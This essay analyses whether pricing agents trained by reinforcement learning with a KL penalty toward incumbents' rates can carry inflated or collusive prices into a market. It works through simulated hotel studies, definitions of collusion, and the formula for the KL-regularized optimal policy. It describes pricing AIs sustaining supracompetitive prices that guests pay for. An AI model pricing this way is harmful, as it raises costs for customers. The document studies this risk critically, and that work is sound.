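# Can AI Pricing Agents Trained on Existing Markets Lock In Collusive Prices?

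## Pricing agents, imitation priors and the meaning of collusion

A pricing agent is software that sets or recommends prices for a seller. Firms in travel, entertainment, retail and online platforms have adopted such software over the past decade. According to the OECD's background note *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the software typically forecasts demand, estimates how each possible price would affect revenue, profit or market share once competitors have responded, and applies the best one in near real time. Competition authorities worry mainly about collusion, meaning that sellers' software might keep prices above the level that competition would produce. Much of the research on this concerns agents that find high prices by themselves. However, some agents learn partly by imitating prices that sellers already charge, so they may be copying high prices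 that existed before the software.

Suppose a new hotel opens in a town with several established hotels (the incumbents). It has no booking history, so its developers train its pricing agent on the rates the incumbents have posted over the last few years and penalise the agent for straying far from them. If those rates came from healthy competition, the new hotel has learned to price sensibly with little effort. But the incumbents may have been charging too much, perhaps because they once had an agreement or because none of them bothered to undercut the others. The newcomer would ordinarily be the seller most likely to cut prices, but it enters at the inflated rate, even though nobody who works there has agreed to anything or knows that the rate is inflated.

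### How such an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The agent tries a price, observes a reward, such as the night's revenue, and shifts towards the prices that earned more. It ends up with a policy, which gives the probability of charging each possible price in each situation the agent can observe. A situation might include the days left before the stay, the rooms unsold and the rivals' recent rates.

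Behaviour cloning trains a model without a reward. The model learns to reproduce the prices sellers charged in each recorded situation, whether or not those prices made money.

The new hotel's developers combine the two methods. They fit a model to the incumbents' prices, which gives them an imitation prior, a probability distribution over prices learned from observed sellers. They then train an agent by reinforcement learning, but subtract a penalty from its reward that grows as its own price distribution departs from the prior. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The agent's score is its revenue minus β times the divergence, where β is the penalty strength. At β = 0 the agent maximizes revenue alone, and at a very large β it effectively copies the incumbents. Because the penalty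 applies to the whole distribution, an occasional unusual discount lowers the score only slightly. Discounting on most nights lowers it a lot, especially if such discounts were rare among the incumbents. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, trained a simulated hotel this way on a rival's posted rates.

A developer could also use the cloned policy only as a starting point and then train on reward alone. Zhu and Chang found in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026) that later training on revenue can erase the copied behaviour. A penalty for departing from the cloned policy, by contrast, keeps pulling the agent towards it throughout training.

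### Why developers want a prior

Trial and error in a live market costs money. In 2018 engineers at Alibaba began letting learning agents set prices for thousands of products on Tmall, a large Chinese retail site. *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains why the agents did not start from scratch. A slightly wrong price could quickly lose a large sum, and they had no accurate market simulator to practise in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports a similar constraint on automated advertising bids at Meta. Random variation of about 5% in the bids reduced performance by roughly half a percent during two weeks of data collection, and that was near the most the platform would accept.

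Learning from scratch is also slow. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) note that two learning agents in a much-cited simulation needed about 1.5 million rounds to settle on high prices, or about four thousand years at one price a day. In the simulated online shop of *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026), an agent that starts with a model of how customers respond to prices earns about $25 less in total than the best possible policy, or 3% of one season's revenue. Tabular Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that has no such model, earns $49,456 less over 500 seasons, or about sixty seasons' revenue, and is still earning 9% less than the best policy at the end.

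These figures support starting an agent with some knowledge, but they offer little support for starting it with rivals' prices, since the successful agent in that shop had a model of its customers. Copying competitors is one of several ways to make learning practical. In a 2015 trial that Rawat describes, five Shanghai hotels of the Hanting brand used an agent that learned from their own bookings, and its random experiments could move the average discount only one step from the best value found so far.

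A second reason to use an imitation prior is that agents trained on reward alone tend to find crude shortcuts. In an early run, Zhu and Chang's simulated hotel, trained only to maximize revenue, always charged the lowest available rate and earned less than the later version with a prior. That looks more like poor learning than fierce competition. Still, a developer who tries to prevent undercutting may remove some price cuts that guests would have welcomed.

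### Where the prior comes from

The most innocent source is the seller's own pricing history. Alibaba's agents first trained on records of how specialists and rules had priced the same products. Liu and colleagues also limited each agent to prices between the product's lowest and highest over a chosen past period. No rival is involved, but an agent limited this way can never discover a competitive price below the lowest price from that period.

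In the hotel example, the training data come from rivals' public prices, which anyone can collect from a booking site. The particular danger is circularity. If every hotel in town trains on the others' rates, this year's prices become next year's training data, and costs and customers influence the result only through the reward.

A software vendor that serves many competing sellers can also pool data that they would not show one another. Under the British competition authority's guidance, quoted in the OECD's note, a firm may lawfully feed public data into a pricing algorithm, but combining competitors' sensitive information in one vendor's tool could amount to collusion. The usual legal theory for such cases is the hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an agreement among competitors organised through a common partner. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) records that renters have sued RealPage,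 whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging coordination through a shared vendor.

Another possible source of a prior is the text on which a large language model was trained. Because the model is already trained, a firm can use it to set prices without a long and costly learning period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives this as a reason to study these models. Whatever the model has absorbed about pricing is a prior only in a loose sense, because the text presumably contains advice and argument about prices as well as prices themselves, and nobody at the firm chose it or could list the sellers whose prices it includes.

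### Competitive, monopoly and merely high prices

Whether the incumbents' rates are too high depends on the competitive price, which is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, given what the others charge. This is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also uses it to define competitiveness. The competitive price need not equal cost. Harrington (2019) notes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that a firm may have market power of its own, as a hotel with the only sea view in town would, and can then price above cost without help from its rivals. A high margin therefore doesn't prove that a rate is above the competitive price.

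Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive, however it came about. The monopoly price is the one that would maximise the sellers' joint profit, as if a single owner ran them all. Researchers place a market between these two levels with the collusion index, which Luo and colleagues define as

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

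where each term is profit per seller. It runs from 0% at the competitive outcome to 100% at the monopoly outcome.

A market with two sellers and two prices is enough to illustrate these definitions. In each round, both sellers simultaneously choose a high or low price and earn the following profits.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 3 to each | 1.5 to the seller, 3.5 to the rival |
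| **Seller prices low** | 3.5 to the seller, 1.5 to the rival | 2 to each |

A seller whose rival prices high earns 3.5 by pricing low and 3 by pricing high. If the rival prices low, those profits fall to 2 and 1.5. Pricing low earns half a unit more either way, so the competitive outcome is for both to price low. Yet both would earn more if both priced high, and their joint profit of 6 is the largest in the table, which makes this the monopoly outcome. The index here is the average profit minus 2. If one seller prices high and the other low, the average is 2.5 and the index is 50%, although one seller is plainly taking advantage of the other. Despite its name, the index measures profit and doesn't show how the sellers came to earn it.

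Identifying collusion requires looking at how sellers behave. In explicit collusion, sellers agree to keep prices up, either directly or through a go-between. In tacit collusion, they have no agreement, but prices stay high because each seller expects its rivals to retaliate if it cuts its price. Harrington defines both kinds of collusion as firms following strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. In his simplest example, a firm prices high as long as every firm has done so in the past, and prices low forever after any firm has not. In the two-price market, a seller that undercuts a rival following this rule gains half a unit in that round and loses a full unit in every later round, so a seller that cares enough about later rounds keeps its price high. Harrington compares this arrangement to a contract that enforces itself.

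Under the American and European rules that Harrington reviews, the offence is agreeing on prices, so firms that independently reach the same high price have generally done nothing unlawful.

Prices can also be high without an agreement or a threat. Harrington's example is a government price floor set above the competitive level. The OECD's 2023 note cites research on software that instantly matches any price cut, which leaves rivals little reason to cut prices, so prices rise across the market even without collusion. The new hotel may be another example. If its agent charges the incumbents' rates only because the penalty discourages other rates, it is neither making nor responding to a threat, so it is not colluding under Harrington's definition.

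Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without humans designing them to do so. The new hotel would arguably qualify. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) also focuses on prices, describing algorithmic collusion as independent algorithms that may learn to exhibit or sustain supracompetitive prices. The broad definition makes sense from the point of view of guests, who pay the same either way. The narrow one is more useful for deciding what to do, because changing the training would lower a price caused by a penalty in training but might not lower one sustained by retaliation.

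### Three things "lock in" can mean

An anchored price is a high price that lasts only while the agent is penalized for departing from its prior. In the two-price market, an agent that prices high earns half a unit less profit in every round than it would by pricing low, whatever its rival charges in that round. An anchored agent still prices high because the penalty for departing from the prior is larger than that loss. To test whether a high price is anchored, one can remove the penalty by setting β to zero, let the agent keep learning in the same market, and see whether its price falls.

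A price is self-enforcing if the response each seller expects from its rivals is enough to stop it from cutting the price. A steady high price does not establish this, because rivals have no cut to respond to while everyone complies. A researcher has to force one seller to cut its price and record what the others do next. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the signature of tacit collusion is that the other sellers punish the cut and then return to the high price.

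With a start-dependent price, learning reaches the high price only from some starting policies. Two agents that start with high prices and seldom experiment may never discover that a price cut would be profitable, while two that start low may stay low, even with the same customers and costs. Detecting this requires rerunning the whole training from different starting policies, with the rewards unchanged and no penalty. Luo and colleagues found collusive outcomes among agents that start from pretrained policies, but no evidence of credible threats, meaning threats that a seller would find it worthwhile to carry out. A high index alone is therefore not enough to infer that credible threats sustain the high price.

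More than one of these can hold in the same market, and any one test can mislead on its own. If the price stays high after β goes to zero, the penalty was not its only support, but the price might be self-enforcing or start-dependent. A prior can also carry over the incumbents' responses to rivals, not just their price level. If the prior takes account of rivals' recent rates and the incumbents used to answer price cuts with their own, an agent trained to stay close to it will do the same. A forced price cut would then provoke what looks like punishment, though the agent may have no reason of its own to punish. To find out whether the threat would outlast the training, an investigator has to force the cut after the penalty is gone and the agent has had time to relearn.

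## Simulated hotels trained to price like a competitor

In May 2026, Zhu and Chang released two papers about a simulated hotel that learns its rates from an established rival. They wanted a pricing agent that behaves like an experienced competitor, and they mention collusion only briefly, among the limitations in the second paper. But their results are the most direct evidence so far on how an imitation prior affects prices, because they trained agents with and without one in the same market.

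### The market and the rival

Each of two hotels has 30 days to sell 100 rooms for the same night. Every day, each hotel posts one of seven prices, from 100 to 220 in steps of 20. In ordinary conditions, about seven potential guests arrive per day, or roughly 210 over the 30 days for 200 rooms. Each guest books Hotel A, Hotel B or neither. A lower price at one hotel attracts some guests who would have booked the other and some who would have booked neither.

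Hotel A learns how to set its prices, while Hotel B follows a fixed rule that Zhu and Chang tuned by hand. The rule raises Hotel B's price as its rooms run out, as the night of the stay approaches and as market conditions strengthen. Hotel B's prices still depend indirectly on Hotel A's, because if Hotel A undercuts it, Hotel B has more unsold rooms and the rule sets a lower price than it otherwise would.

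Hotel A observes its own unsold rooms and booking pace, the market conditions and Hotel B's last three prices. It cannot see how many rooms Hotel B has left, so Hotel B may charge 120 one time and 160 another in what looks to Hotel A like the same situation. Zhu and Chang measured how much this matters by training a model to predict Hotel B's price. It was right 77% of the time with Hotel A's information, and 95% once they added Hotel B's unsold rooms. They therefore had the agent learn a distribution over Hotel B's prices, since an agent that always copied the most likely price would use the common prices too often.

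### Training toward the rival's prices

Zhu and Chang first fitted an imitation prior that gives the probability of each of Hotel B's seven prices in any situation Hotel A can observe. They then froze the prior and trained Hotel A with the daily reward

reward = (price × rooms sold that day) ÷ 100 − β × KL(Hotel A's price distribution ‖ prior),

where 100 is the number of rooms and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A room sold at 140 adds 1.4 to the reward. In the main runs β was 30.

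By a rough calculation, that penalty is strong. When an agent charges one price with certainty, the divergence equals minus the natural logarithm of the prior's probability for that price. Hotel B charges 100 about 5% of the time. On a day when the prior gives 100 that same probability, committing to it produces a divergence of about 3, so at β = 30 the agent loses 90 points, compared with a whole season's revenue of about 108. Even at β = 1 the agent loses 3 points, as much as it earns from selling three rooms at 100, and only about seven guests a day are choosing between the two hotels.

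### What the agents charged and earned

Zhu and Chang's main measure is revenue per available room, which is the season's revenue divided by the number of rooms, sold or unsold. The average rate is the same revenue divided by the number of rooms sold. In the early runs, Hotel A learned from revenue alone using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each price and picks the price with the highest estimate. Zhu and Chang used PPO for the second paper, which adjusts the probability of each price directly. The DQN figures below come from the first paper and the others from the second.

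| How Hotel A learned | Revenue per room | Rooms filled | Average rate | Hotel B's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, revenue only | about 104 | about 95% | about 109 | not given |
| PPO, revenue only | 93.6 | 73% | 127.7 | 134.2 |
| Copy of Hotel B, then PPO on revenue only | 96.1 | 71% | 136.7 | 135.2 |
| Copy of Hotel B only (behaviour cloning) | 107.9 | 77% | 140.4 | 140.7 |
| Prior with β = 30 | 108.1 | 77% | 140.3 | 140.6 |

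The agent with the prior charged and earned more than either agent that learned from scratch on revenue alone. When Hotel A used revenue-only PPO, the two hotels together sold about 153 rooms at an average price of about 131. When it used the prior, they sold about 154 rooms at an average price of about 140, so guests paid more for nearly the same number of rooms.

The PPO agent's average rate was below Hotel B's, yet it filled fewer rooms, 73% against 80%. A hotel that undercuts sensibly should gain guests, so the agent was probably discounting on the wrong days, which makes 131 a poor estimate of the rate competition would have produced. The agent charged 100 on 13% of days and 220 on 4%, whereas Hotel B rarely charged 100 and almost never charged 220. Zhu and Chang tried giving the agent a memory and, separately, letting the training process (though not the agent itself) use the number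 of rooms Hotel B had unsold. Revenue per room stayed near 95 in both cases.

A better comparison keeps the training method fixed and changes only β. Zhu and Chang report the results of these runs as differences between Hotel A and Hotel B.

| β | Revenue per room | Rooms filled | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 | −3.0 points | +1.2 |
| 1 | −0.9 | −0.6 points | +0.1 |
| 30 | +0.03 | +0.2 points | −0.4 |

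With no penalty, Hotel A charged slightly more than Hotel B on average and sold fewer rooms. Raising β moved Hotel A's average rate down towards Hotel B's. Zhu and Chang do not give the price levels for these runs, so Hotel B's rates may have shifted too. Still, the result doesn't fit the simple explanation that training on revenue pushes prices down and the prior keeps them up. Without the prior, Hotel A's average rate was about 109, about 128 or just above Hotel B's, depending on how Zhu and Chang set up the learning.

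With the prior, Hotel A charged what Hotel B charged, so the result was much more predictable. Behaviour cloning did almost exactly as well as the full method. Zhu and Chang acknowledge this and conclude that the prior accounts for most of the behaviour they wanted. In a market with inflated prices, this means that at β = 30 the agent's own revenue has very little influence on what it charges.

The closest either paper comes to removing the penalty is the third row of the first table, where Hotel A started as a copy of Hotel B and then trained on revenue alone. Its average rate was 136.7, about nine points higher than that of the PPO agent that started from scratch with the same reward and rival. This hints that the final price depends on the starting point. But training also left the agent with revenue of 96.1 per room, when it could have earned 107.9 by remaining an unchanged copy. Its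 final rate is therefore poor evidence of what a competent learner would charge.

### More rooms, or a cost per room

Two further tests give evidence on whether the agent can still respond to its own circumstances at β = 30. In the first, Zhu and Chang gave Hotel A 120 rooms and left Hotel B at 100. The agent with the prior earned 92.0 per available room, 0.8 more than a pure copy (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.4). The gain came from extra sales of less than one room per season. Both versions charged an average of 141 and left about 42 rooms empty.

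This test is too weak to show that the penalty prevented a discount that would have filled the hotel. The 100-room hotel already had 23 empty rooms in a typical season, so adding 20 rooms gave it little additional reason to cut prices. Zhu and Chang also don't report a 120-room agent trained with β = 0, the comparison needed to see what the penalty changed.

The second test was smaller but more informative for this question. Zhu and Chang counted only the part of each price above 100, as if every occupied room cost the hotel 100. A sale at 100 then earns nothing, so a hotel maximising this reward has no reason to charge that price. Yet the agent's price distribution for Hotel A differed from Hotel B's by no more than about half a percentage point at any price. If Hotel B kept charging 100 about 5% of the time, as it did elsewhere, then so did Hotel A. The improvement over a pure copy was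 within the noise.

In that test, the prior kept some of Hotel A's prices lower than was in the hotel's own interest. The penalty depends only on the distance from the copied prices, so it discourages profitable increases as much as profitable cuts. A hotel trained this way would be slow to pass on either increases or decreases in its costs.

### Whether the rival's prices were too high

These results do not show that Hotel B's prices were above the competitive level. Zhu and Chang did not compute a competitive price for their market, because their aim of matching Hotel B did not require one. The revenue-only agents' prices cannot serve as that benchmark, because those agents earned less than they would have by copying Hotel B.

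There are faint signs that modest undercutting might have raised earnings. Zhu and Chang gave one DQN agent a forecast of Hotel B's price, and it charged 1.2 less than Hotel B on average and earned 0.5 more per room. Another agent, penalized specifically for undercutting, charged 0.6 less and earned 0.6 more. But undercutting also takes revenue from the rival, so an agent can earn more than Hotel B without earning more than it would have by matching Hotel B's price. The penalized agent earned 107.7, slightly less than the agent with the prior.

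Zhu and Chang classed both as failures because their prices did not match Hotel B's closely enough, which was reasonable for their purpose. In a market with a cartel, though, an agent that found a profitable discount would fail under the same scoring, while one that copied the cartel's prices exactly would pass.

We also can't conclude much from an average rate of 140 on a scale from 100 to 220, because limited capacity can raise the competitive price. A seller with few rooms left gains little by undercutting, since it cannot serve many more guests. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) calculated how large this effect can be in a model of airlines and hotels. To find the competitive price, they assumed that each seller chose its prices for the whole season in advance, subject to its limited stock, and searched numerically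 for a set of prices that neither seller would want to change alone.

Friedrich and colleagues use a demand model that is standard in this field. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) gives the model's competitive price as 1.47 and its monopoly price as 1.93 when cost is 1 and stock is unlimited. The stock limit in Friedrich and colleagues' main experiments raised the competitive price to 1.69, almost halfway to the monopoly price, without any collusion. If stock shrinks to the amount a monopolist would sell, the competitive price equals the monopoly price.

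The effect is probably weaker in Zhu and Chang's market, where hotels usually have rooms to spare. Someone could calculate it with a similar method, but they would have to account for random guest arrivals, because demand in Friedrich and colleagues' model isn't random. Until someone does, Hotel B's price of 140 could be competitive, inflated or even too low.

### Two trained agents facing each other

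Hotel B follows a fixed rule in the main experiments, which limits what they can show, so Zhu and Chang also let trained agents compete with each other. They used the agent with the prior and a "student" that had learned to imitate it. The student sees its own last three prices instead of its rival's. They froze both policies, so the agents kept setting prices but stopped learning.

Two copies of the agent with the prior charged an average of 138.9 and filled 77% of their rooms. Two students charged 139.0, and mixed pairs charged about 139.4. So the rates stayed within two points of Hotel B's, although neither hotel still used Hotel B's rule. If Hotel B's prices had come from a cartel, rates in this market would have stayed close to the cartel's after it ended.

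However, a frozen agent cannot learn that undercutting is profitable. No penalty applied during these matchups, but the agents were not learning either, so the stable rates do not show whether the price was anchored or self-enforcing. Zhu and Chang likewise say that the test does not show what would happen if both hotels kept learning.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show that stable prices between frozen agents can be misleading, because the agents are no longer searching for more profitable responses. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents without any prior, froze them at high prices, and calculated each agent's most profitable response to its partner's frozen policy. In 1,023 of the pairs, at least one agent could have gained by changing its behaviour, and the best deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average.

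Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen agents with agents from other training runs, and about 80% of the price increase above the competitive level disappeared. Zhu and Chang's agents had trained only against Hotel B, and they kept their rates when paired with each other. The results probably differ because the high prices in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study depended on two particular agents having learned together, whereas each of Zhu and Chang's agents had learned Hotel B's price level. An entrant can bring a copied price into a market even if it has never interacted with the other sellers there.

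Zhu and Chang warn in the limitations of the second paper that if the available market record is noisy, biased, collusive or commercially undesirable, their method "will preserve that flawed discipline". They advise developers to decide which prices are worth preserving before training on them. They did not train an agent on collusive prices, so the warning is an inference from how the method works. The inference is well supported for the training itself, because an agent at β = 30 is almost a copy of whatever it learned from. It is less certain that a collusive price would last among rivals that are free to undercut it.

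### The missing experiment

To settle that, a researcher would need a market whose competitive and monopoly prices are known. Simulated sellers would first hold a cartel price long enough to leave a record of it. A new agent would then train with a KL penalty that pulls its pricing towards that record, while its rivals keep learning and could discover that undercutting is profitable. Finally, the researcher would set the penalty's weight, β, to zero and let all the sellers continue learning. Repeating the experiment with a record from competitive sellers would show how much of the final price was due to the cartel.

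Nobody appears to have published this experiment by early December 2026, although several groups have run parts of it. Friedrich and colleagues used a market with a known competitive price and rivals that learn, but their agents started without any copied prices. Luo and colleagues let pretrained agents keep adapting to new opponents, but they pretrained the agents by having them play each other, without records from an existing market. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) also used a market with known benchmarks and learning rivals in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, but in their main experiment every agent began with the best price against a rival that prices at random.

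Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, come closest to the last step. They took a small language model that initially priced far above the monopoly level and trained it on profit against copies of itself, with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Within 50 rounds of training, its price had fallen to about the competitive level. This suggests that a high starting price need not last without such a penalty. But the model's starting price was so high that it earned only 13% of the competitive profit, so both sellers would have gained by cutting prices together. At a cartel price, sellers would lose by cutting together, and a seller could gain only by cutting alone.

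## How a penalty for departing from observed prices moves the price

We can use algebra to work out part of what the missing experiment would show. The best policy under a reward with a KL penalty has an exact formula, so for any record of past prices and any penalty strength β, we can calculate how often a well-trained agent would charge a high price.

### The best policy under the penalty

Let μ(p) be the probability that the prior gives to price p, and π(p) the probability that the agent gives to it. Let u(p) be the profit the agent expects from that price, given how its rivals behave. The agent's score is

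score = Σ π(p) u(p) − β Σ π(p) ln[π(p) ÷ μ(p)],

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the agent moves a sliver of probability from one price to another. Its profit changes by the difference in u between the two prices, and its penalty changes by β times the difference in ln[π ÷ μ]. At the best policy no such move helps, so u(p) − β ln[π(p) ÷ μ(p)] must be the same for every price. Rearranging gives

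π(p) = μ(p) × exp(u(p) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent starts from the incumbents' distribution and reweights each price by its profit, more strongly the smaller β is.

Only the ratio of profit to β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without the units of profit. Zhu and Chang make this point about the β of 30 in their hotel simulation. In a market like theirs, today's sales leave fewer rooms for tomorrow, so u(p) must be the reward over the rest of the season, including later penalties. At β = 30, one price has to earn about 21 points more than another (30 × ln 2) for the agent to double the odds of choosing it over the other, relative to the prior. That difference equals the revenue from fifteen extra rooms at 140, so the agent ended up almost copying Hotel B.

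### A high price with no threat behind it

In the two-price market from the first section, a high price always costs the seller 0.5 in the current round, so the formula reduces to one line:

odds of a high price = odds in the prior × exp(−0.5 ÷ β).

If the incumbents priced high 90% of the time, the prior odds of a high price are 9 to 1. At β = 1, the agent multiplies these odds by 0.61 and prices high 84.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 0.0067 and prices high only 5.7% of the time. It prices high half the time when β equals the loss from pricing high divided by the log of the prior odds, which is 0.5 ÷ ln 9, or about 0.228.

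| High prices in the incumbents' record | β = 0.1 | β = 0.228 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 10% | 27% | 38% | 48% |
| 90% | 5.7% | 50% | 77% | 84.5% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The agents in the β = 1 column have the same costs, customers and reward, and no threat or agreement supports their prices. An agent that learned from mostly low prices charges the high price 6.3% of the time, while one that learned from mostly high prices charges it 84.5% of the time, because the penalty anchors each agent to the prices it learned from.

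In the last row, the penalty at β = 0.1 largely preserves a 99.9% record, though it is too weak to preserve a 90% one. The record of a cartel whose members rarely cheated therefore holds the agent to the high price more strongly than the record of a looser cartel with the same high price. If a price never appears in the record, its prior probability is zero, and the agent never charges it at any positive β, however profitable it would be. A neural network fitted to the record usually gives unseen prices some tiny probability, so the penalty discourages them very strongly but does not rule them out.

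Zhu and Chang also tried a simpler method, which adds β × ln μ(p) to the reward for the price the agent charges. Nothing in this method favours mixing prices, so its best policy is generally a single price. In the two-price market, the agent would always price high if β were above 0.228 and always price low if it were below. In the hotel simulation, the best setting they found left Hotel A earning 2.3 less per room than Hotel B, compared with a difference of 0.03 under the full penalty. Two developers could therefore both describe their agents as "trained to stay near market prices" and get quite different pricing.

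All of this describes the best policy, which a learning agent can miss, as Zhu and Chang's revenue-only agents did.

### Who pays for the anchor

In the two-price market, the sellers' average profit is 2 plus the share of prices that are high, so the collusion index equals that share. When two agents both have the 90% prior and β = 1, each earns 2.85 and the index is 84.5%.

If the owner of one agent removes its penalty, that agent always prices low and earns 3.27. The other still prices high most of the time and earns 1.58, less than the 2 it would get in full competition. The index is still 42%. The penalty therefore lowers the profit of the agent that has it, and an owner who compared profits with and without it would have a good reason to drop it. The anchored price lasts only if owners don't make that comparison or can't make it cheaply.

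The rival in this market prices low regardless, so an anchored seller cannot change the rival's price. In many real markets, though, a seller's best price is higher when its rival's price is higher. Suppose two hotels have no costs, and each sells a number of rooms equal to 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. Each hotel's most profitable price is 3 plus a quarter of its rival's price. The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. If the penalty holds one hotel at 6, the other's best reply is 4.5. Guests at the second hotel pay more than the competitive price even though that hotel has no penalty and is maximising its own profit. It earns 40.5, compared with 32 under competition, while the anchored hotel earns 27.

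Similarly, in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), one language-model seller held its price high and a rival that could not see that price learned to charge a little less.

With a finite penalty, the anchored hotel would not stay at exactly 6. Suppose the incumbents' prices were spread in a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula then gives a bell curve for the anchored hotel's prices too, centred on a weighted average of 6 and the hotel's best reply. The weight on 6 is 1 divided by the variance of the incumbents' prices, and the weight on the best reply is 4 ÷ β, where the 4 reflects how sharply profit falls in this example as the price moves away from the best reply. At β = 1 the two weights are equal. If only one hotel is anchored, it charges 5.03 on average and its rival charges 4.26. If both are anchored, they charge 5.14 on average,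 because each hotel's high price also raises the other's best reply. If the standard deviation had been 0.25 instead, both would charge 5.68. As with the disciplined cartel, steadier prices in the record keep the agent closer to them.

### The same penalty in games

Researchers developed this penalty for board games before anyone applied it to hotel prices. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that play well but still play like people. Their method, piKL, subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitates human players, which gives the formula above. They tested it in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, using a version in which players can't talk. With the right penalty, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as a pure imitation of human play and scored 1.4 times as much as that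 imitation. With a weaker penalty, it slightly outscored agents that had none. Staying near human behaviour helps in Diplomacy because a player needs others to cooperate, and they cooperate in human ways. Sellers have the same incentive to fit in with each other, but when they do, their customers pay higher prices.

If the prior gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the standard form of quantal response equilibrium, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In this equilibrium every player makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they would reduce its payoff more, and each player correctly expects the others' mistakes. The 50% row of the table above is the two-price case. An agent with that prior prices high 38% of the time at β = 1 because it is imprecise, so some high prices would appear under a penalty even if nobody had ever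 colluded. To measure the effect of training on a cartel's record, an investigator should compare the agent with one trained on a competitive record at the same β, as well as with one that has no penalty.

Jacob and colleagues prove two results about the policies their agents end up with, and only one carries over to pricing. For any number of players and any payoffs, an agent's average policy ends up no further from its anchor than a fixed number divided by β (which they write as λ), because an agent gains nothing by departing so far that the penalty exceeds the added reward. This bound also applies to sellers, so a strong enough penalty keeps prices near the recorded ones in any market.

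The other result is that a small penalty leaves the agents close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Jacob and colleagues prove this only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that penalised learners converge to a unique equilibrium, again only in such games. But two sellers can both gain at their customers' expense. In the two-price market, a weak penalty still leads to nearly competitive prices, but only because pricing low is always more profitable there. Other markets can have several equilibria, especially when sellers meet repeatedly and can punish a price cut. Neither theorem rules out the possibility that the prior determines which equilibrium the agents reach and that they stay there after the penalty is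 removed.

The Diplomacy work also gives a reason to doubt that anchored prices would last. Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agent, Diplodocus, on the assumption that the other players were under penalties of various strengths, some a thousand times stronger than the penalty it mostly used for its own moves. Diplodocus could therefore predict the others' conventional play and depart from it when that helped it win. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in a tournament with 62 human participants. The equivalent in pricing is a seller that expects its rivals to stay near the old prices and undercuts them, as the seller that earned 3.27 did above.

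### Frozen priors and updated priors

Everything so far assumes a fixed prior, but developers might refit it from time to time to recent prices that their own agents helped to set. Suppose every seller in the two-price market uses an agent at β = 1, and the developers refit the prior to the agents' own prices before each new training. Each agent trains separately and correctly learns that a high price costs it 0.5, so each training lowers the log-odds of a high price by 0.5. The share of high prices starts at 90% and falls to 84.5%, 77%, 67%, 55% and 42.5% over the first five trainings, and to 5.7% after ten.

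That last figure is the same as the result of a single training at β = 0.1. Each refit carries forward the price cuts from previous trainings, so ten trainings at one penalty strength have the same effect as one training at a tenth of that strength. Agents that learn from each other's prices therefore do not necessarily preserve those prices, as long as profit has some influence at every step. The decline can be very slow, though. High prices become the minority after about 4.4 × β trainings, so at β = 10 it takes 44 trainings, or 44 years if developers retrain once a year.

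With a frozen prior, the decline stops after the first training. The agents price high 84.5% of the time after one training and still do after a hundred, because every training starts from the same record.

Researchers usually freeze the anchor. Zhu and Chang froze their prior, and Bakhtin and colleagues kept the same human anchor throughout training. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which applies the method to the cooperative card game Hanabi, keeps the anchor fixed to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions. Bakhtin and colleagues found that drift in agents that started from human play and then trained without a penalty. Drift makes a game-playing agent a worse partner, but in a pricing agent it might restore competition.

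Updating the prior isn't always enough, either. Suppose half of each new record comes from the agents and half from human managers who keep pricing high 90% of the time. At β = 1, the share of the agents' prices that are high then falls only to about 72% and stays there, because every refit includes the managers' prices. If the record contains no low prices, refitting changes nothing, because reweighting by profit can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

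### When sellers share one model

The decline under an updated prior depends on each agent judging correctly what a high price costs its own seller. A vendor that advises competing sellers and learns from their pooled results could get this wrong. Cao and Hu (2026) analyse such a case in *LLM Collusion*. They had large language models in mind, but the mathematics applies to any shared source of price advice. Their June revision is titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, arguably the better name because no seller in their model threatens or rewards another.

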